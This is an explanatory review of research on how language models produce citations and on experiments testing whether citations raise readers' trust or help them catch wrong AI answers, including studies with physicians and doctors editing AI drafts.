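The result shows that this model often cited a document because it contained the right words, but it is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. The original source could still be among the documents, so the model may have taken the answer from there and cited the altered document as well. A loose phrase about emperor penguins at the end of an article on penguins might also look like real support, which could explain why relevant documents were cited so much more often than random ones.

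In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what triggers a citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model each question twice, once with a document that answered the question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated document of the same form. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If a copied part made the model more likely to open a bracket for a citation than to end the sentence, that part contributed to citing.

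The model seems to cite largely because the document names what the question asks about, and less because the answer came from the document. An early layer linked "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activity at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation.

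Citing also proved partly separate from answering. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the parts of the model involved in citing, the model supplied more than 90% of the missing citations, and the accuracy of its answers changed little. In a harder test that required several documents, the same change raised the share of questions with exactly the right citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

The study tested one small model, and its main experiment used very short documents. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was a good sign that a document was relevant. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test of whether the model cites a document just because the name matches. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they don't know how often it ignored the document.

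SelfCite's training method tries to tie citations to the text that affected the claim. For a claim $r$, cited sentences $E$ and the full set of sentences $C$, the model earns the reward

$$\text{reward} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the cited sentences alone make the claim likely. The second is high if the claim stays likely without them. Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 60% with only the cited sentences and 10% with only the rest of the document. The reward is $\log(0.6/0.1) \approx 1.8$. If the model gives the claim 60% either way because the fact was in its training data, the reward is zero. A good citation can also get a low reward if another part of the document repeats the same fact, because the claim stays likely when the cited copy is removed.

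If a model writes a claim from memory and attaches a source afterwards, the citation is post-rationalised, and the requirement to cite has not made the claim more accurate. The citation is still useful to a reader who opens it, if it supports the claim.

### Which sentences models cite

Systems also differ in which claims they leave uncited. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models often answered yes/no questions without citing anything, especially when only the prompt asked for citations. On the biomedical questions, about 82% of citations were to the first two of the five documents provided with each question.

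Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more, and gave the same 2,596 pairs to eleven models. People chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time. Mistral Small chose them 48% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were within a percentage point of the human rate. The largest gap was 14 percentage points, and the paper's figure of 22.6% is the relative difference.

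People chose to cite sentences with personal names 52% of the time, compared with 41% for Llama 70B and 51% for Claude. People therefore had hardly any preference for citing names, and the gap mostly reflects a tendency in some models not to cite them. People most strongly preferred citations for medical claims, where the models also agreed with them most.

These were forced choices between existing sentences, so they don't measure how many numbers or names go uncited when a model writes its own summary. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the disagreement between models and people may be due to individual taste. Even the best model matched the human choice only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the human choices improved agreement by about 9% to 12% in three of five models and slightly reduced it in the other two.

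## Experiments on whether citations raise trust

Citations can change how much readers trust an answer even when its wording stays the same. Researchers measure this effect by randomly varying the citations people see and asking how much they trust the answers.

### One citation, five citations or none

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues tested their prediction that citations raise trust, using a website they had built. Each of 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own, and the site cut each answer to at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

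The site, not ChatGPT, supplied the citations. It searched Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so all the citations were post-rationalised. It displayed the top result, or the top five, as numbers in brackets, and a web address appeared only when a participant moved the mouse over a number. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came from other participants' questions, so they were relevant to the answer only by chance.

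| Citations shown | Average trust (1–10) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised average trust by 0.37 points and five raised it by 0.44. These effects are small, about 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations, because ratings varied from answer to answer with a standard deviation of more than 2 points. The 0.07-point difference between one citation and five could easily be chance. Ding and colleagues suggest that one citation may be enough to reassure people, but the data would also fit a further gain of up to about a quarter of a point from the four extra citations.

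The evidence that citations raised trust is weaker than the published p-values suggest. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, but each person gave about ten of them, and some people rate everything highly. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in ratings comes from lasting differences between people, and each person gives $m$ ratings, the margin of error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

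After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The paper doesn't report $\rho$, but with $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the margin of error would nearly double, and the 95% range would run from about 0.05 to 0.74. With $\rho = 0.5$, the range would include zero.

### Valid and random citations

According to the paper's abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random. In the adjusted analysis, trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, and only 0.13 points higher than with no citations. Ding and colleagues report no test of that 0.13-point increase. A rough calculation from the number of ratings gives a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the true effect could be zero.

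The 0.27-point gap in ratings between answers with valid and random citations is puzzling, because the citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them. Participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If the whole gap came from these checked answers, ratings of those with valid and random citations would have had to differ by roughly 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so those with valid citations would have needed an average above 10, the top of the scale.

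Ding and colleagues tested whether people trusted later answers less after finding an irrelevant address, and found no significant drop. Some of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones.

If so, the overall increase of about 0.4 points is the best estimate of how much a citation that nobody inspects raises trust, whether or not the link is relevant. The experiment's design then supports the abstract's claim about random citations better than the adjusted analysis does. The same reasoning weakens the claim that valid citations earned more trust, since most readers had no way to know whether a citation was valid or random.

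### Why checkers trusted answers less

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may not have caused this, although the abstract's description of a decrease in trust when people checked makes it sound that way. Ding and colleagues randomly assigned the citations but not the checking, so the participants who checked may already have been doubtful.

A hypothetical example shows how large a gap this could create. Suppose a fifth of readers are sceptics who rate every answer 6 and check 30% of them, while the other readers rate every answer 8.5 and check 5%. Overall, readers check 10% of answers, about as many as in the experiment. The checked answers average 7.0 and the unchecked ones 8.1, even though checking never changes anyone's rating.

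Ding and colleagues also compared answers whose random citations had been checked with answers without citations. The averages were 7.55 and 7.73, which did not differ significantly, and they concluded that a random citation does not increase trust once someone has checked it. This comparison has the same problem, because it compares answers that some readers chose to check with all the answers that another group saw.

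The recorded checks were also weak evidence that people had examined the sources. The site recorded a check when the mouse passed over a citation number, which revealed a web address but none of the page's text. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. The people who saw five may have been more curious, but they were also more likely to pass over a number by accident.

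To measure how checking a source affects trust, researchers would have to randomly choose which readers open it. They would also have to record what those readers find, because a page that confirms the answer should raise trust and an unrelated page should lower it.

### Wrong and invented links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, randomly varied the design of AI search results shown to a large, representative sample of the US population. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. Links and citations raised trust, even when they were wrong or invented. This is evidence that a citation can reassure people without supporting the answer, and it is more direct than Ding and colleagues' comparison. But in a large sample, even a small increase can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't mean the links changed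 many people's minds.

Participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average. Some may have trusted accurate AI answers too little, so raising trust is not always harmful. But an invented link is a poor way to correct this, because it raises trust without giving readers any evidence that the answer is right.

Li and Aral also tested uncertainty highlighting, which marks how confident the AI is in parts of its answer. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the information, whether it showed high or low confidence. A company that wanted people to trust its product would have a reason to add links and leave out the highlighting, even if the links were poor and the highlighting was accurate. Approval from other users also raised trust and disapproval lowered it, which fits the idea that people look for signs of endorsement.

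### Source icons on right and wrong answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which neither previous experiment shows. Its participants were 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. In June 2025, each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation on a phone for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug.

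Half the versions of the answer were wrong. One advised watering a plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight. Another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, giving an acceleration of 8 instead of 2. The medical answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

The researchers also randomly varied what appeared with the answer:

- nothing extra
- a label reading high or low confidence
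- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a remark that experts agree

Participants rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partially accurate and 4 mostly accurate. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the typical reader thought a wrong answer was fairly accurate. A randomly chosen participant who saw a right answer would give a higher rating than one who saw a wrong answer only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

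When people saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised their average rating of an answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, almost exactly as much as a correct answer did. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was correct, and they found no sign that readers responded to the indicator differently when the answer was wrong.

Source icons alone had the highest average for perceived accuracy, at 3.79, compared with 3.66 for both percentages and speech bubbles. No two indicators differed significantly in perceived accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons. Source icons and confidence labels scored significantly higher on trust than percentages, by 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations, but not significantly higher than no indicator. People trusted the gardening answers more than the medical ones by 0.25 standard deviations, which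 was larger than either of those differences.

The experiment is weaker evidence that icons have no effect than its large sample suggests. The paper's statistics imply that 4,107 people saw some form of confidence information. That leaves 1,044 who saw either source icons alone or nothing extra, which is about 520 per group if the groups were equal. With groups of that size and a correction for all the comparisons among six designs, the experiment would have about a 50% chance of missing an effect as small as the one in Ding and colleagues' study.

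Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they would trust the chatbot. Trust no longer differed significantly between indicators, but it was now almost two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the groups with confidence information, trust rose by 0.45 points when people learned that the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned it was wrong.

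An icon doesn't protect a chatbot's reputation once people know about a mistake, which is reassuring. But readers of AI summaries usually aren't told about mistakes, so the relevant rating for them is the first one, which participants gave before they learned of the mistake. At that stage, participants could hardly tell that anything was wrong.

### Why the results differ

Ding and colleagues found a significant increase over no citations, and Warren and colleagues did not. Chance could explain that, because the effect is small and the relevant groups in the second study were of modest size. The experiments also differed in ways that could affect the result:

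| | Ding and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | Participants' own | Assigned, on three topics |
| **Answers per person** | About ten | One |
| **Display** | Live website | Screenshot |
| **Citations** | Numbers that revealed a web address | Icons |
| **Object of the rating** | Each answer | The chatbot's responses |
| **Trust scale** | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| **Date** | March 2024 | June 2025 |

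People who ask their own questions probably care more about the answers and know more about the subject. That could make them more attentive to citations, or less dependent on them. They may also ask questions they already partly know the answers to. In Ding and colleagues' data, factual questions scored 0.37 points higher than others and political ones 0.31 higher, about as much as a citation added. The researchers suspect people phrased political questions in ways that invited agreeable answers.

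Assigned questions remove that variation, but participants may not care about the answers, such as how to look after a snake plant. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that people had less reason to engage with the indicators because they had no decision to make. Each participant also saw only one example, so they couldn't learn over several answers whether the sources were good.

Participants who see only a screenshot can't look up a source and find that it is irrelevant, as they could on a live site, so a screenshot experiment measures only the impression that the icons make. People can infer a lot from such cues. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, one of whom said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had actually done research. Another took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer.

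Real products fall between the two designs. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems and concluded that references in their interfaces are often static decoration. If readers rarely open the references, an experiment with icons may be more realistic than it seems.

The raw numbers are also hard to compare because a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point slider is not equivalent to 0.4 on a five-point scale, so the effects above are given in standard deviations as well. The comparison is still imperfect, since one study asked about trust in a particular answer and the other about trust in the chatbot's responses. A reader may believe what a chatbot says about plants and still hesitate to trust it in general. Ratings in the first study were already close to 8 out of 10 without citations, which left little room for an increase.

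Familiarity may have changed the effect as well. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. The share of searches about Covid that received an AI answer rose from 1% to more than 66%. Links beside AI answers were probably less novel in mid-2025 than in early 2024. They may have become less persuasive, or people may have come to expect them and to distrust answers without them. Nobody has run the same experiment at both dates, so this is a guess.

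### Trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones

Ding and colleagues did not assess whether ChatGPT's answers were right, so their results don't show whether an average trust rating of 7.73 was too high or too low. If nearly all the answers were right, the citations may have removed some unwarranted doubt.

An average rise in trust can also hide whether citations help or harm readers. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong and citations raise average trust by 0.4 points. Readers might trust the right answers about 0.44 points more and the wrong ones no more than before, which would be an improvement. The average would be the same if they trusted the wrong answers 4 points more and the right ones no more, which would be very harmful. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which answers were right and report the effect of citations on right and wrong answers separately. Even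 then, ratings measure trust and not reliance, so they can't show what share of wrong claims readers accept.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, came closer by asking which of two answers people trusted more. The researchers had made one answer better by giving the system more relevant source passages. Participants first compared the answers as plain text, then saw them again with accurate information about their sources or what they left out. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 of 300 afterwards.

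This change is much larger than in the other experiments, but citations alone didn't cause it. In two of the three versions, the better answer came with its supporting passages, while the weaker one carried a notice that it couldn't be traced to a source. That notice may have caused much of the change. Ordinary products seldom attach such a warning to their own answers, and people might still have preferred a weak answer if it had plausible links. The third version pointed out missing topics and used no citations, yet people switched to the better answer in 19 cases, compared with 23 for a list of sources and 27 for links beside each statement.

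The sample was also small, with 21 participants, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants saw the same pair twice, with new information the second time, which may have suggested to them that they should change their minds. Their comments still help show when sources matter. Several people relied on sources for factual questions but dismissed them for matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film.

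Citations may better help readers tell correct claims from incorrect ones when they show the evidence directly. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the steps and results of the data analysis behind a claim. In one online experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the underlying code. The researchers suggest that people found the steps and results easier to follow than the code.

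## Experiments on whether citations help people reject wrong answers

A citation helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones if it makes them accept more of the right ones, fewer of the wrong ones, or both. To measure this, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers, vary the evidence shown with each answer, and record which answers people accept.

### Links beside answers to hard questions

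Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Every question had two possible answers. One question asked whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

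Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and came with or without three links. That makes eight types of response, and each participant saw one of each. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. Nobody told them that half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

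| | Theta right | Theta wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without links or an explanation, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the right answers were surprising and the wrong ones sounded more plausible. With links, participants agreed with right answers 6.2 points more often and with wrong answers 10 points less often, which improved the gap between the two by 16.2 points.

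When Theta also gave an explanation, links improved the gap by only 7.6 points, 8.6 points less than without one. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, almost back to the 78.2% for answers alone. A rough calculation from the number of answers gives the 7.6-point improvement a margin of error of about 9 points, so links may have no benefit when there is an explanation. The 8.6-point difference has a margin of about 13 points, and Kim and colleagues' own analysis found no significant interaction between links and explanations. The averages therefore suggest, but don't establish, that explanations weaken the benefit of links. Whether they do matters for AI summaries, which resemble an answer with an explanation more than a bare yes or no.

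Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, participants who saw only an answer were right 44.5% of the time, and those who also saw links were right 52.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of the final answers were wrong.

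Whether a system that provides links should also explain its answers depends on how accurate the system is. In this experiment, adding an explanation to the links lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong and raised it by 6.5 points when Theta was right. If those effects held elsewhere, adding explanations would raise people's overall accuracy with any system that is right more than 57% of the time, but people would also miss more of that system's errors.

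### What happened when people opened the links

Participants opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases where they could. Of the 308, 189 never opened any, while 45 did so every time. The next table combines responses with and without explanations:

| | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 |
| Links shown, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 |
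| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 |

People chose whether to open the links, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

People who were shown links but opened none also seem to have resisted wrong answers slightly better than people who saw no links, by 4.7 points. If the two groups would have done equally well without links, those who opened none account for almost half of the improvement on wrong answers. The difference could be chance, since its margin of error is about 5 points. But it could also be real, because the screen showed full web addresses and some of them gave the answer away. For example, one address under the answer that our eyes do not have more than a million moving parts included the words "over 2 million working parts".

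That question also shows a weakness in the materials. The researchers counted "yes" as the right answer, but Theta's explanation for it included the caveat that the individual components may not be moving parts, so a reader could reasonably have disagreed.

Some of the increase in agreement with right answers may come from the experiment's design. Each participant saw some responses with links and some without, and 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking links. In a product that always shows links, readers could not make this comparison.

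Participants who opened a link still agreed with 63% of the wrong answers, even though they spent about 2.1 minutes on a question instead of 1.1. One likely reason is that many of the sources didn't address the mistake. Kim and colleagues collected the links by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. For example, the wrong answer that more people have been to the Moon's surface than to the bottom of the Mariana Trench came with two links to pages about moonwalkers and one to an article about what has been found in the trench. A reader could confirm that twelve people had walked on the Moon but not learn how many had reached the bottom of the trench. The right answer came with a link to a list of the people who had reached the bottom.

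A source is more useful when it contradicts the answer directly. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, but then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

People can accept a wrong answer even when its explanation contradicts itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, then concluded that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This 13.6-point difference is larger than the 5.9 points by which links reduced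 agreement with explained wrong answers. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have been easier for other reasons.

These results concern good citations. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links would presumably not help and might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

### Physicians and cited passages

Chanda and colleagues tested 46 specialist physicians using CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, had to rate whether each passage supported that answer, and could keep or change their own.

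Checking took the physicians fairly little effort because the screen showed the passages with relevant sentences highlighted, so they didn't have to open a web page or search through a report. It was also compulsory, since they couldn't continue without rating the passages.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. The paper's counts are enough to work out what happened in each combination of right and wrong answers:

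| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

The two middle rows give relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the rates of accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

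Physicians switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was correct and gave up their own correct answer 35.4% of the time when CORA was wrong. CORA was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have scored higher by always copying it.

The paper reports 23 decisions in which a physician changed a right answer to a wrong one, but only 17 are in the row where CORA was wrong. The other 6 must come from the first row, where CORA's answer matched the physician's initial right answer. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these 6 cases. They may be slips, or a cited passage may have seemed to favour another option. Either way, the physician was not following wrong advice, so only the 17 could be overreliance.

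The passages helped physicians recognise right answers that CORA had given. But when a physician and CORA were both wrong, reading the passages never led the physician to the right answer (last row of the table).

### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

The result that most worried Chanda and colleagues appears when the disagreements are split by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

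| | Switched to CORA's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw support | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 11.7 |
| Saw no support | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) | 26.0 |

Physicians kept only 8 of their 23 right answers when they thought that a passage supported a wrong answer, but they kept 23 of 25 when they saw no such support.

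The physicians seem to have acted largely on whether they thought the citations supported CORA's answers, so the outcome depended on how well that judgement separated right answers from wrong ones. In these disagreements, they saw support for 71% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked supportive, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to think the citations supported CORA's answer.

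A hypothetical example shows how much of the gap doubt alone could produce. Suppose physicians are unsure of their first answer in half of the 48 decisions. When unsure, they give it up 70% of the time and see support in CORA's passages 75% of the time. When sure, they never give it up and see support 25% of the time. Suppose also that the passages don't affect any decisions. Physicians would abandon 52% of their right answers when they saw support and 18% when they didn't, a gap of about 35 points, compared with 57 in the study. So doubt could explain much of the result, but it would have to be very closely tied to the ratings to explain all of the result.

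The groups are also small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% range for the share of right answers that survived apparent support is 17% to 53%, compared with 79% to 100% for the other group. Because these ranges don't overlap, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Every physician saw citations, so the overall rise in accuracy doesn't show whether the citations helped. CORA's answers might have helped just as much on their own. Physicians also had a second chance to think about each question, but this probably contributed little, since none of them corrected a wrong answer when CORA was wrong too. A comparison group that saw the answers without the cited passages would have shown what the citations added.

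### Citations that show how a chatbot calculated a number

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (November 2026) compared people who saw citations with people who did not. The researchers showed three groups statements about visitors to an online shop, such as the share who came from a particular country. One group also saw a citation panel with the steps and results behind each statement. The second group saw the code and its output instead, and the third saw only the statements.

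Each of two experiments had 90 participants, who rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 to +3. All the statements in one experiment were right. In the other, four were wrong, which makes it the better test:

| | Right statements | Wrong statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citation panel | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

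This is by far the clearest separation of right and wrong claims in any of these experiments, but the citations were not the only cause. In the experiment with errors, the citation panel imitated an automatic fact-checker by marking in red each wrong claim and the step or number that contradicted it. Participants could therefore reject a claim because of its colour without following the analysis. The markings were always correct, whereas a real checker would miss some errors, and readers might then assume that unmarked claims were right.

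The group that saw code had no such markings, so its results better show the effect of evidence alone. Its members rated wrong statements 1.6 points lower than people who saw only the statements, even though more than half had little or no programming experience. Some errors were easy to find in the output. According to one statement, the US had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, but the figure in the output was 1,844. Other errors took more thought to find. For example, the chatbot's code left out the age filter, so the chatbot presented the share of all visits that came from email, 45%, as the share for people aged 45 to 70.

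In the experiment with errors, people who saw the citation panel rated the chatbot as less reliable overall than people who saw code (0.77 versus 1.80). Citations that expose errors may therefore make a company's product look worse. The experiments measured only ratings, so they don't show whether participants would have made better decisions.

### Passages, full articles and AI explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence for judging AI answers. They asked 162 people to each mark 15 AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation written by an AI model.

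The paper reports how often each group accepted answers and how often its judgements were right. If $r$ is the share of right answers that people accepted and $w$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$\text{acceptance} = 0.7r + 0.3w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7r + 0.3(1 - w)$$

Solving these for each group gives approximate values:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Seconds per answer |
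|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 | 25 |

The paragraphs let people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the full article did, in less time. They also led people to reject more answers, both right and wrong. People who read an AI explanation were fastest but missed most of the errors. Much of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. Those differences were not statistically significant.

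The comparison puts AI explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Its explanations still sometimes included objections to a wrong answer. Explanations that gave reasons for and against each answer might have worked better.

When the answer was a list or summary, such as a study's main finding, accuracy was highest with the full article. It was significantly higher than with the AI explanation, but not significantly higher than with the three paragraphs. A longer answer can draw on many parts of an article, so three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check it.

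The experiment had no group without evidence, so it doesn't show how much any of the three helped. Irons and colleagues also excluded data from people who hardly looked at the evidence, so their results are a poor guide to how often ordinary readers would catch the same errors.

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested how people respond to answers with unrelated citations. Participants could press a button to see the source, then adopted or rejected the answer. When they checked the source, they adopted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of answers with an unrelated one. They checked 70% of sources when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't.

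The pilot had only six participants. Half of the answers were wrong, but the results aren't reported separately for right and wrong answers. The averages are also hard to reconcile. They imply that participants who did not check adopted 99% of answers with unrelated sources and 62% of those with matching ones, although they had not opened the sources to see which ones matched. The pilot suggests that people reject answers when they see an obviously irrelevant source, but it provides little evidence on whether they reject wrong answers.

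### When citations help

These experiments suggest that two things have to happen for a citation to help someone reject a wrong answer: the reader has to look at the source, and the source has to make the error visible. A simple model shows how this competes with the reassurance that a citation gives. Suppose readers accept a share $a$ of wrong answers without citations, and a citation adds $b$ to that share through reassurance. A share $v$ of readers look at the source, and it reveals the error to a share $h$ of those who look. If everyone who sees the error rejects the answer, then

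$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = (a + b)(1 - v \times h)$$

The citation reduces overreliance only if

$$v \times h > \frac{b}{a + b}$$

If readers accept 80% of wrong answers and the reassurance from citations adds 5 percentage points, the right-hand side is 5.9%. When a quarter of readers open the source, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, at least 24% of those readers have to find the error there for citations to reduce acceptance of wrong answers. When only one reader in twenty opens it, citations increase acceptance even if everyone who opens the source finds the error. Warren and colleagues' experiment used screenshots, so $v$ was zero and the source icons could reassure readers but not help them check the answer.

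The value of $h$ depends on the source and on how the system displays it. It was probably low for the links about moonwalkers, which were accurate but didn't give the number needed. It was high for the red markings in the data chatbot, which pointed to the contradiction. CORA's physicians read every passage, so $v$ was close to 1, but they still thought the passages supported almost half of the wrong answers in their disagreements with CORA. They needed passages that addressed the exact point in dispute, or a better way to tell a passage about the right disease from one that established the answer, because more checking alone would not have helped.

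The effort of checking affects both steps, since people who have to search a web page may not look at all, or may give up before they find the relevant sentence. A short quotation beside the claim is easy to check and works well for catching a wrong number or name, because the reader can compare the two directly. It works less well when the quotation is accurate but leaves out a condition stated elsewhere in the source, such as the age group a figure applies to.

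A citation that doesn't show support for a right answer can also make people reject it. In Irons and colleagues' study, participants accepted 91% of right answers when given the full article but only 84% when given three paragraphs, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out the evidence. Physicians who started with a wrong answer and saw no support for CORA's right one kept their wrong answer in 33 of 50 decisions.

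## Experiments on how well people catch errors in AI text

To remove an error from an AI draft, a reviewer has to look at the passage, notice that it is wrong and correct it. If reviewers look properly at a share $l$ of the errors, notice a share $n$ of those and correct a share $c$ of the ones they notice, then

$$\text{share of errors removed} = l \times n \times c$$

A reviewer who looks at 80% of the errors, notices half of those and corrects 90% of the ones they notice removes 36% of all errors. If they looked at everything, they would still remove only 45%, because most of the errors they leave in are ones they looked at but didn't notice.

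*From authoring to editing* makes a similar distinction for AI-written clinical notes. A safe system needs reviewers who can find the errors and who actually do the review. Studies of these tools in use mostly measure how much time and effort doctors save, which doesn't show whether reviewers can find errors or whether they do the review.

### Doctors editing faulty replies

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. The other two missed medical emergencies, one a possible blood clot and the other a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that the draft dismissed as a stomach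 bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two thirds of the AI drafts that contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Five caught the error involving ketoacidosis.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked the facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians correct names, doses and test details, but also make many edits that turn paragraphs into lists or move text between sections.

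After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Some of that trust was reasonable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error. But many of the doctors who thought the drafts were safe must have just sent a dangerous one.

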